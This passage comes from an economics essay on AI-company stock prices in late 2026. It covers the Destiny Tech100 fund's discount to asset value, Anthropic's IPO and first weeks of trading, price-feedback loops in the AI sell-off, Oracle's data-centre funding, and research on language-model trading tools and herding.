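By November 2026 the premium had become a discount. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026) reported that an investor on X had bought shares at $24.26 on the morning of Anthropic's listing and put the discount at 35 per cent. At that discount, the asset value was 24.26 / 0.65, or about $37.32 a share. The table divides this value among the holdings he listed.

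| Holding | Share of the fund | Value per fund share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40% | $14.93 |
| Anthropic | 21% | $7.84 |
| OpenAI | 13% | $4.85 |
| SpaceX | 8% | $2.99 |
| About 30 other start-ups | 18% | $6.72 |

Cash is worth its face value, so a buyer was paying $9.33 for private holdings valued at $22.39, a discount of 58 per cent. SpaceX's shares had been trading since June, and Anthropic had sold shares the night before. Those two stakes and the cash came to $25.76, more than the fund's share price. If the figures were right, investors were giving the OpenAI stake and 30 start-ups a combined value below zero.

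Something similar happened in March 2000, when the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and promised to give the rest to its shareholders. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, showed that the Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share were worth $63 more than the 3Com share itself. The mispricing was unmistakable because both companies' shares were publicly traded.

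The evidence on Destiny is weaker. Its asset value may have been out of date, AI shares had been falling, and funds that own shares in a company before it lists usually have to wait months to sell them. But if the fund still valued Anthropic at $965 billion, as in Anthropic's May funding round, the listing added roughly $4 a share to the value of the fund's assets and made the discount even larger.

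### Were buyers paying for access?

Paying a premium can be rational. Until November 2026, most people could not buy Anthropic's shares directly. Insider Monkey's *Retail Investors Are Chasing Anthropic Before an IPO* described a WallStreetBets thread of 2 September in which users looked for indirect ways to invest in the company, including Destiny. Someone who thinks Anthropic is worth much more than its valuation at its last funding round, and has no other way to own it, may sensibly pay more than the fund's published value.

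Scarce access can explain a moderate premium but not one of 2,070 per cent, because only 21 per cent of the fund is in Anthropic. A buyer who thinks the company is worth twice the fund's estimate should pay a premium of 21 per cent for the fund. For the Anthropic holding alone to justify a premium of 100 per cent, the buyer would have to think the company worth nearly six times the estimate.

Destiny's price fall in 2026 can be explained quite well by investors' new ability to buy SpaceX and then Anthropic directly, which left them little reason to pay extra for a fund. Destiny's shares closed at $41.79 on 5 June, according to FinancialContent's *Destiny Tech100 Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:DXYZ) Stock Quote* (2026), and had lost 42 per cent by the morning of Anthropic's listing, even though Anthropic's valuation had risen by more than half since May. EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls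 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026) reported that Destiny fell another 4.8 per cent just before Anthropic's shares began trading, while a similar fund, Fundrise Innovation Fund, fell 8.6 per cent.

But the end of scarcity should only have removed the premium. A 35 per cent discount needs another explanation, which could be fees, doubts about the other start-ups, or the investor pessimism that Lee, Shleifer and Thaler describe.

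A discount does give professional investors a way to profit. Saba Capital, a hedge fund known for buying closed-end funds at a discount and pressing them to return money to shareholders, already owned more than a tenth of Destiny. On 24 November it bought another 208,774 shares at $24.25, according to Insidervault's *DXYZ insider trading* (2026). The same records show that Destiny's chief executive, Sohail Prasad, had sold $14.0 million of its shares since July 2025 and bought $1.8 million.

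Betting against a premium is harder. The usual method is to sell the fund short and buy what it owns, but an investor who cannot buy private shares cannot complete the trade. This extreme case of the limits to arbitrage helps explain how the 2024 premium could grow so large.

### Futures on companies without listed shares

Before Anthropic listed, people could also bet on its value and OpenAI's through futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. A future is a contract whose value depends on the later price of something else. These contracts gave no ownership of either company.

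Traders keep the price of a future on a listed share close to the share price. If the future is too expensive, they sell it, buy the share and hold both positions until the contract ends. They can't easily do this with a private company, so until it lists, the future's price depends almost entirely on what the people trading it believe.

Taboga included both contracts in his study of Kimi K3. Over the two days around the model's release in July 2026, the Anthropic future lost 1.8 per cent and the OpenAI future lost 5.0 per cent. He warned that few people traded them, that their design and the kind of people using them might also affect their prices, and that their returns were not directly comparable with those of shares.

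When trading is thin, a single sale can move the price even though nobody has learned anything about the company. Suppose the last trade was at $100, and the only offers to buy are for 500 contracts at $98 and another 500 at $95. If someone who needs cash sells 1,000 contracts, the last recorded price falls 5 per cent to $95. In Nvidia's shares, an order of that size would be one of thousands and would barely affect the price.

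The gap of about three percentage points between the Anthropic and OpenAI futures is therefore weak evidence that investors thought K3 was worse for OpenAI. Comparing the two futures with Zhipu, which lost 35.1 per cent, is more useful, because thin trading is unlikely to hide a fall that large in both contracts.

Prices from before a listing can still reveal optimism. Cornelli, Goldreich and Ljungqvist (2006), in *Investor Sentiment and Pre-IPO Markets*, studied European companies whose shares small investors could trade informally before they listed. High prices in this early market predicted the price on the first day of official trading well, but low prices did not. Shares with high early prices also tended to do badly later. Their explanation is that large investors sell to small investors who are too optimistic, but keep their shares when small investors are too pessimistic.

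### Anthropic's first two weeks

Strong demand led Anthropic to price its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its planned range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might have to issue (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The offer raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and the total reached $93.5 billion once the banks had used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the offer for individuals (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). If individuals bought the full 20 per cent, their purchases made up about $16 billion of the original $81.3 billion.

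The prices below come from BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

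| Time | Price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | +34% |
| Close, 19 November | Just over $97 | +17% |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | −1% |
| Lowest price that week | $73.85 | −11% |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | +28% |
| Highest price, 3 December | $123.18 | +48% |

Investors who got shares at $83 were 17 per cent ahead after one day, while anyone who bought at the first trade had lost 13 per cent. American share indexes closed at seven-month lows that day, so the general market may have caused part of the fall from the opening price.

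The AI label explains much less of how Anthropic's shares then moved. Other AI shares rallied on Monday 23 November, but Anthropic's did not, and the next day Anthropic's fell by as much as 13 per cent. The cause was not clear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Dan Ives of Wedbush suggested that investors were moving into other companies. Traders had exchanged almost 500,000 options on the shares by noon, and were split between betting on a further fall and on a rebound.

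Anthropic's shares gained 10.98 per cent on Friday 27 November, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.31 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The shares rose another 15.9 per cent the following Monday. On 3 December they gained 8.3 per cent and closed at a record, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). The next day, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) described another fall in AI shares.

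The price rose 67 per cent from its low to its high in less than two weeks. A modest revision to investors' growth forecast can produce such a change. In the earlier example of a fast-growing share, raising the forecast from 5.5 to 6.5 per cent lifts the price from $80 to $133. But investors need a reason to raise their forecast of perpetual growth by a whole percentage point, and it is hard to find one from those days that was specific to Anthropic.

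An event study helps little here because a newly listed share has no past returns from which to estimate alpha and beta. With an assumed beta of 2, the abnormal return on 27 November was 10.98 − 4.62, or about 6.4 per cent, but nobody could know whether that beta was right.

Some of the buying came from index funds, which have to own the shares in the index they follow, whatever the price or anyone's opinion of the company. BNN Bloomberg reported an estimate that these funds could buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year. The index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic at the close on 30 November, the day the shares rose 15.9 per cent. Since everyone knew the date in advance, well-informed traders should have bought earlier and spread the rise over several days. Perhaps they did, as the shares had also gained in the two previous sessions.

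### Was the first-day rise unusual?

Anthropic's first-day gain of 17 per cent was close to normal. Loughran and Ritter (2004), in *Why Has IPO Underpricing Changed Over Time?*, put the average first-day gain for American companies at 7 per cent in the 1980s, almost 15 per cent from 1990 to 1998, and 65 per cent in 1999 and 2000. By that measure, investors reacted much more calmly to Anthropic than they had to the average internet company.

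Companies may have good reasons to sell their shares cheaply. In Rock's 1986 model, informed investors buy heavily in good offers and avoid bad ones. Other investors therefore get more shares in overpriced offers than in cheap ones, so they take part only if offers are cheap on average. Hanley (1993) found that companies that set their price above the planned range, as Anthropic did, tend to have larger first-day gains. Banks seem to leave some profit for the large investors who revealed how much they wanted the shares.

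Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 before the banks used their option. The shares had risen $14 by the close, so the company could in principle have raised nearly $14 billion more.

Other evidence suggests that sentiment matters more. *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2011) used Google searches to measure interest in companies before they listed, and found that more searches went with larger first-day gains and worse returns later. Few companies can have attracted as much attention before listing as Anthropic, and some small investors sold AMD shares to buy Anthropic's on the first day. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell by 13 per cent within hours, so the opening price is better evidence of excitement than the closing price.

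The small number of available shares probably made the swings larger. The $93.5 billion offer was only about 6 per cent of a company valued at $1.5 trillion. In 1977, the economist Edward Miller explained that when investors disagree about a share's value and cannot easily sell it short, a smaller supply raises the price because the most optimistic investors can buy all of it. Suppose 100 investors value a share at every whole dollar from $50 to $149, and each has enough money to buy 1 per cent of the company. If half the company is for sale, the price has to fall to $100 to attract enough buyers. If only 6 per cent is for sale, the six most optimistic investors can buy it all at $144, even though the average opinion is the same.

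Two weeks of trading is too little to show whether Anthropic's buyers were too optimistic. Ritter (1991) found that investors who bought newly listed American shares at the end of the first day had, three years later, 83 cents for every dollar they would have had from investing in similar companies. Brav and Gompers (1997) traced most of this poor performance to small companies without venture-capital backing, so the pattern may not apply to Anthropic, which is worth more than a trillion dollars.

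Miller's argument can be tested earlier. People who held shares before a listing usually promise not to sell for about six months, and when that period ends the number of shares for sale can increase several times over. Field and Hanka (2001) found that prices fell by an average of 1.5 per cent around the end of such restrictions, even though investors knew the date in advance. If a few optimists are setting Anthropic's price, it should fall by considerably more than that when the other 94 per cent of the company can be sold.

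## The fall in AI shares from October 2026 and the loop from prices back to stories

Anthropic listed six weeks into a long fall in AI share prices. The S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October 2026 and had fallen 11.6 per cent by 20 November, according to *Steve Eisman on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement and AI Market Risk* (2026), 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of a podcast by the investor Steve Eisman. Reporters mostly blamed company results, a scandal at Nvidia, politics and interest rates rather than any one viral post.

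In the earlier episodes, the question was whether a story had moved a price. A falling price also gives people something to write about, and it can reduce the money available to the companies they write about. If either effect is strong enough, the price can keep falling after the original news has stopped affecting it.

### From the October record to early December

On Thursday 29 October, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent (Wilkins, 2026, *Stock Market Bloodbath Spikes Fears of AI Bubble Bursting*), their largest one-day fall since the company listed 22 years earlier. The fall cut its market value by almost $500 billion (Miller, 2026, *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*). Investors had new facts to react to. Advertising sales were weak and revenue was lower than expected (Marketplace, 2026, *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today*). Alphabet had also spent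 $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the quarter, more than the $42.3 billion its operations brought in (EconoTimes, 2026, *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow*).

The results included some good news for AI, since revenue at Google's cloud business had doubled in a year. Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reported that four out of five shares in the S&P 500 rose, so the panic did not spread to the whole market.

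The next day is a better candidate for a loop. The Nasdaq 100 was down 2.6 per cent by late morning, and Amazon had opened about 2 per cent lower even though its cloud business was still growing well. Amazon had given investors one new reason to worry, a capital expenditure figure of $220 billion for 2026. But much of the coverage was about Thursday's fall in Alphabet's share price. Bloomberg's headline, *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026), presented one company's fall as the reason for doubts about others.

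Nvidia's shares then swung even more. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on Thursday 12 November after admitting an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the US Justice Department was investigating over possible breaches of export rules. *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (AFP, 2026) put Nvidia's loss that week at about $800 billion. The shares fell more than 13 per cent at the opening (ABC News, *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, 2026) but closed only 4.34 per cent down, leaving the company worth more than $4 trillion (Talk Fuse, *Nvidia shares recover from 14% fall after Jensen Huang quits*, 2026). Tangermann (2026), in *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*, thought many investors saw a bargain because the business was still strong.

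Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, days after refusing to. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the shares opened 33 per cent higher at $165.57, still far below October's record of $239.24.

The two reactions are hard to reconcile. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so a value of $4 trillion means a price of about $165, almost exactly where the shares opened when Huang came back. They had fallen to about $124 before then, so they rose by about 33 per cent on his return. If losing him lowered their value by 4 per cent, getting him back should not have raised it by that much.

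The share price probably reflected some of the expected loss from Huang's departure before he resigned. When he was reinstated, President Trump also said his administration had assured Nvidia that it had no national security concerns about Huang's return, and that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him. Shareholders could reasonably expect milder penalties than they had feared the week before. But a third of the company's value is a large gain for that change in expectations, and part of it probably reversed earlier overselling.

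The table shows how far the S&P 500 fell and recovered. The first two levels are estimates from the percentage changes that 24/7 Wall St. and KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) reported. The rest come from KSL, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) and Xinhua's report on 4 December.

| Close of trading | S&P 500 | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
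| Tuesday 6 October | About 7,820 | 0% |
| Friday 20 November | About 6,910 | 11.6% |
| Friday 27 November | 7,297 | 6.7% |
| Tuesday 1 December | 7,404 | 5.3% |
| Friday 4 December | 7,297 | 6.7% |

On 4 December investors reacted to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 per cent below its internal target. SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, swung from a 15 per cent gain to a 7 per cent loss in one Tokyo session, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). In New York, AMD fell 8.02 per cent and Broadcom 7.82 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

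Interest rates cannot explain that day's fall, because bond yields went down, which should have helped companies whose profits lie far in the future. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Nvidia's fall of 7.81 per cent is harder to attribute to a single cause, because senators had questioned Huang the day before and Semafor had reported that the company would probably miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

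Most of the large falls therefore came after hard facts, which leaves less for a feedback loop to explain than talk of a bursting bubble suggests. But the facts explain when the selling started much better than how large it was.

### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose bad news takes 2 per cent off AI shares. Journalists report the fall, and people post about it. Some readers who missed the original news see the posts and sell. Their sales push the price down a little further, which brings more coverage and more selling.

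If each 1 per cent move causes a further move of g per cent, the total is:

2 + 2g + 2g² + 2g³ + … = 2 / (1 − g)

With g at 0.5, the successive falls are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 per cent and so on. They add up to 4 per cent, so the loop doubles the effect of the news.

| g | Total fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 20% |

The total is very sensitive to g when g is high. If g is 0.9 and an economist estimates it at 0.8, the estimated total will be half the true one. If g is 1 or above, the total grows without limit, so even minor bad news would eventually send the price towards zero. Most small falls fade away, so g must normally be well below 1, though it could rise for a few weeks.

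Borrowing is one reason a fall in share prices might lead to more selling. A fund with $100 of its own money and $100 of loans can own $200 of shares. If the shares fall 10 per cent, they are worth $180 and the fund still owes $100, so its own money is down to $80. To get back to borrowing one dollar for each dollar of its own, it has to sell $20 of shares. That is a dollar of shares sold for every dollar lost, even if nobody at the fund has read a post or changed their mind about the shares. In Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley said that a lot of "fast money" had cut its borrowing and left technology shares during November.

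### Do people follow prices?

The loop depends on people changing their opinions because prices have changed, and there is good evidence that they do. Tetlock found that the Wall Street Journal column was more pessimistic the day after the market fell. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six sources of data on investors' expectations between 1963 and 2011. Investors expected high returns after share prices had risen and low returns after they had fallen, roughly the opposite of what standard models imply.

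After the crash of October 1987, Robert Shiller sent out questionnaires and received nearly 1,000 replies, which he described in *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*. He could not find any news story or rumour from the day of the crash or the weekend before it that explained what investors did. They rated news of the price falls themselves as more important than any other news. People are not always good at explaining their own decisions, but their answers are usually better evidence of why they sold than headlines are.

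It is less clear that the extra attention leads to selling. Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, found that individual investors were net buyers of shares just after an extreme one-day move, whether the price had fallen or risen. As with other bursts of attention, far more of the people who notice a share can buy it than can sell it.

So the loop through attention should be stronger when prices are rising. EntreMed and GameStop fit this, since both rose when many new buyers arrived. When prices fall, small investors who notice the headlines may even slow the fall by looking for bargains, as some did on the morning Huang resigned. A fall can feed itself only if most of the selling comes from existing shareholders, including funds with loans to repay.

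### Shiller's and Pedersen's models

Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, used epidemic models to describe how economic stories spread, much as Huynh and colleagues did for posts about DeepSeek. In these models, people pick up a story from others who are telling it, pass it on, and eventually lose interest.

Suppose each teller passes the story to 0.3 new people a day at first, and a fifth of tellers lose interest each day. The number of tellers then grows by 10 per cent a day. As more people hear the story, tellers find fewer new people to tell. Once a third of the audience has heard it, each teller reaches only 0.2 new people a day and the number of tellers stops growing. The story can then fade without anyone refuting it. In Shiller's account of bubbles, rising prices make the story more contagious because people listen to those who have made money.

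*Game On* (Pedersen, 2022) models a market where naive investors learn from a social network. They follow each other, as well as some rational investors, who know what the facts support, and some "fanatics", who never change their minds. Each naive investor's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they follow.

For example, suppose everyone but the fanatics thinks a share is worth $100, and the fanatics think $200. Naive investors give 80 per cent of the weight to each other, 10 per cent to the rational investors and 10 per cent to the fanatics. After one round their opinion is:

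0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = $110

After two rounds the listeners' opinion is $118, and it eventually settles at $150, whatever it was at the start. If the fanatics win followers from the rational investors, so that their weight becomes 15 per cent and the rational investors' becomes 5 per cent, the opinion settles at $175. A rising price could easily win them those followers by making the fanatics look right.

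In the model, well-informed traders may not stop the rise. Those with a short horizon can see that naive investors will be more optimistic next week, so they buy now, which raises the price sooner.

Neither model gives a value for g in a particular month. Shiller has acknowledged that it is hard to show that a story caused an economic event, because the event also makes people tell the story.

### Why g is hard to measure

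An observer sees only the total fall. A 4 per cent fall could come from a 2 per cent shock with g at 0.5, or from news that justified the whole 4 per cent. To tell these apart, the observer would need to know how much of the fall the news justified, which is usually disputed.

Traders who expect a loop to cause further falls will sell at once, so the price may drop by the full 4 per cent within minutes, rather than in a large fall followed by smaller ones over several days. The absence of later falls is therefore weak evidence that there was no loop.

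Economists can also try to estimate the links separately. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that moving $1 into the American stock market raises its total value by about $5. If investors took out $10 for every $100 they lost (an invented figure), the market would lose another $50 and g would be 0.5. If the true effect of a dollar were $3, g would be 0.3 and a 2 per cent shock would grow to 2.9 per cent. If it were $8, g would be 0.8 and the shock would grow to 10 per cent. Estimating how much investors really take out raises the same problem, because those who sell after a fall may be reacting to the news that caused it.

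Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, used a more direct method. From the timing of price changes in S&P 500 futures, they estimated what share of the changes were responses to earlier changes rather than to outside news. The estimated share rose from about 30 per cent in 1998 to more than 70 per cent after 2007. In reply, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, allowed for longer delays between a change and the response, and estimated that the share had been close to 100 per cent all along.

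The disagreement between the two figures is discouraging, and neither is an estimate of g. The method counts price changes in both directions, so it measures how strongly trading activity triggers further activity. A fall that triggers ten small rises and ten small falls counts as very influential, even though they leave the price almost unchanged.

### What brings a loop to an end

As long as g is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the loop ends by itself. Sellers also run out. Jamie Cox of Harris Financial Group told Reuters on 27 November that the market was "so oversold that a bounce was inevitable". On 1 December the analyst Luke Lango told Xinhua that sellers are running out of ammunition "when bad headlines stop producing new lows".

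Such remarks are easier to make after prices have turned. AI shares fell sharply again three days after Lango spoke, and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years. But the S&P 500 stayed well above its November low, so he was at least partly right.

Value investors can also slow the loop, though the limits to arbitrage mean they may buy late. New facts can interrupt it too, as Huang's return did. The market had its best day since April 2025 when Nvidia announced his return, according to KSL.

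Eisman thinks Huang returned because share prices were falling. In his view, the underlying facts had not changed, and Nvidia's board gave in to political pressure to protect AI shares. Trump did say that the American economy needed Huang to lead Nvidia, and he took credit for the decision. If Eisman is right, the loop also worked in the opposite direction, because low prices led powerful people to act in a way that raised them. His argument is plausible, but the board said it had acted in the interests of shareholders and customers, and a petition signed by many employees gave it another reason to bring Huang back.

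Other explanations for November's losses as a whole also limit how much a loop can have contributed. Reuters attributed the losses to fears of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections, and to expectations of high interest rates. Both were new facts and would have hurt AI companies more than most others. Investors also appear to have been moving money between industries rather than out of shares in general. On 2 December, when Nvidia lost over 3 per cent, health care shares gained 1.68 per cent and the Dow extended its longest run of gains since May 2025 (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026)).

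### Oracle and the path through funding

A fall in share prices can also affect the companies' businesses. Companies that build data centres need outside money, and the return that investors and lenders require for it is called the cost of capital. When a company's share price falls, it has to give up more of its future profits for every dollar it raises by selling shares. Lenders also ask for higher interest. A data centre that would earn 9 per cent a year is worth building with money that costs 7 per cent, but not with money that costs 10. If enough companies cancel data centres, chip makers lose orders, and people who sold chip shares because they expected fewer orders turn out to be right.

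On the evening of 9 September 2025, Oracle, which sells databases and rents out computing power, announced that customers had signed contracts for $455 billion of future work, up from $138 billion three months earlier. Its shares rose 36 per cent the next day, from $241.51 to $328.33, although its quarterly revenue and profit had been slightly lower than analysts expected. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI alone had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years.

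The contracts were new and important, so herding isn't needed to explain why the shares rose. It is less clear that the contracts justify the size of the rise, which added about $244 billion to Oracle's market value. If Oracle kept a fifth of the extra $317 billion as profit, it would earn $63 billion, but over years and only after a great deal of building. The rest of the gain depended on customers renewing their contracts or other customers signing new ones.

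To fulfil the contracts, Oracle had to build data centres before OpenAI paid to use them. It sold $18 billion of bonds the same month. In December 2025 it increased its planned capital expenditure for the financial year from $35 billion to about $50 billion, and its shares fell by around 11 per cent the next day. In February 2026 it said it would raise $45–50 billion during the year, up to $20 billion of it from new ordinary shares.

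By late November 2026, Oracle's shares had fallen nearly 70 per cent from their high, according to Eisman's figures. A 70 per cent fall from the September 2025 closing price of $328 would leave them at about $98. To raise $20 billion for data centres at $328, Oracle would have had to sell 61 million shares, or about 2 per cent of the company. At $98 it would have to sell about 203 million, or 7 per cent, so existing shareholders would give up more than three times as much of the company.

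OpenAI is the weak point. More than half of Oracle's contracts, which had grown to about $600 billion, came from it. OpenAI had agreed to spend $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year, which is more than the $50 billion a year it was taking in from all its customers in November 2026. It therefore has to grow quickly or raise the difference from investors, who are less willing to provide money when AI shares are falling. If OpenAI bought less computing, Oracle would need fewer chips. That would quickly affect Nvidia, because five customers account for 70 per cent of what it is owed.

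Most of Oracle's fall could be a sensible response to OpenAI's sales, even though this chain makes it look self-reinforcing. A shareholder who learned that Oracle's main customer was 20 per cent below target had good reason to sell, even if nobody else did. The price becomes a cause in its own right only if Oracle or OpenAI builds less than it would have with the same customers and a higher share price, which nobody can observe directly.

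Economists have looked for the effect in other companies. Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, found that investment by the American companies most dependent on selling shares was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent. That could still be because share prices predict good opportunities. Hau and Lai (2013), in *Real Effects of Stock Underpricing*, addressed this problem by studying companies whose shares fell in the 2007–2009 crisis because investment funds with losses elsewhere had to sell them. Although these falls had little to do with the companies' own prospects, the companies cut investment and jobs more than others in their industries. The effect was concentrated among those that found it hardest to raise money.

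Falling AI shares should affect companies very unevenly. Alphabet's spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $9 billion in the third quarter, but it can easily borrow that amount, which is about a quarter of 1 per cent of its market value even after October's fall. Oracle has much less room to borrow, as does CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and whose shares fell 12 per cent on 4 December. Anthropic raised a record sum in the middle of the slump, so the market was still open to new sellers.

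By early December there was little sign that low share prices had cut capital expenditure. But the latest figures from Alphabet and Amazon came out at the end of October, before most of the fall. Companies also order chips and buildings many months ahead, so a cut would not show up in Nvidia's sales until well into 2027.

The funding path also gives traders an opportunity to manipulate prices. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) models a trader who has no information and sells a company's shares short. The company's managers see the price fall, conclude that investors know something bad about their plans, and cancel a good project. The cancellation makes the company worth less, so the trader profits. This works only if managers learn from the share price, so it should be less of a danger at a company whose managers know more about demand for computing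 than its shareholders do.

### Trading tools that read the same posts

Many investors now ask language models to read the news for them. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) measured how much this affects trading, using evidence from outages, as with Robinhood. Trading volume fell when ChatGPT stopped working, and it fell more for companies that had just published news. This strongly suggests that some people were trading on what ChatGPT told them.

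These tools could make the loop stronger or weaker. Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested part of this question in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by having language models play a trading game that Cipriani and Guarino ran in 2009 with financial professionals in London. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, each player gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, and the price adjusts after every trade. Players should therefore follow their own signals, as in Avery and Zemsky's basic model.

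The professionals rarely herded, but some traded against the trend without good reason, and others refused to trade. The models relied mainly on their private signals and made a larger share of rational decisions than the professionals did. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding.

But they found that models explicitly told to maximise profit could be led to herd when herding was profitable, such as when other people's trades revealed that something had happened. The models had also picked up some human biases.

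Experiments on bubbles support the same conclusion. Henning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, had language models play a classic trading game. Players can work out the asset's true value, but people usually bid the price far above it before the price crashes. The models mostly kept the price near the true value, but their strategies also varied less than people's do.

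That lack of variety matters more in real markets because trading tools often read the same post, whereas Hansen and Lee gave each model its own signal. If 1,000 copies of a model read an essay about falling chip demand and all sell, the herding is spurious, but the price falls as far as it would if they had copied one another.

Suppose 1,000 people each misjudge what an essay means for a share, with a typical error of 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average opinion is typically wrong by 0.6 per cent. If they instead use similar models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 18 per cent. The market price can therefore be less accurate even if each model is more rational than the person it replaced.

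How people instruct the tools could matter as much as which model they use. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) told models in a simulated stock market to act as different kinds of investor, such as value investors, who buy shares that look cheap, and momentum traders, who buy shares that have been rising. The models followed these instructions consistently. After a 10 per cent fall in Nvidia, a tool told to act as a value investor would tend to buy, while one told to trade on momentum would tend to sell. If most users ask for momentum trading, g rises.
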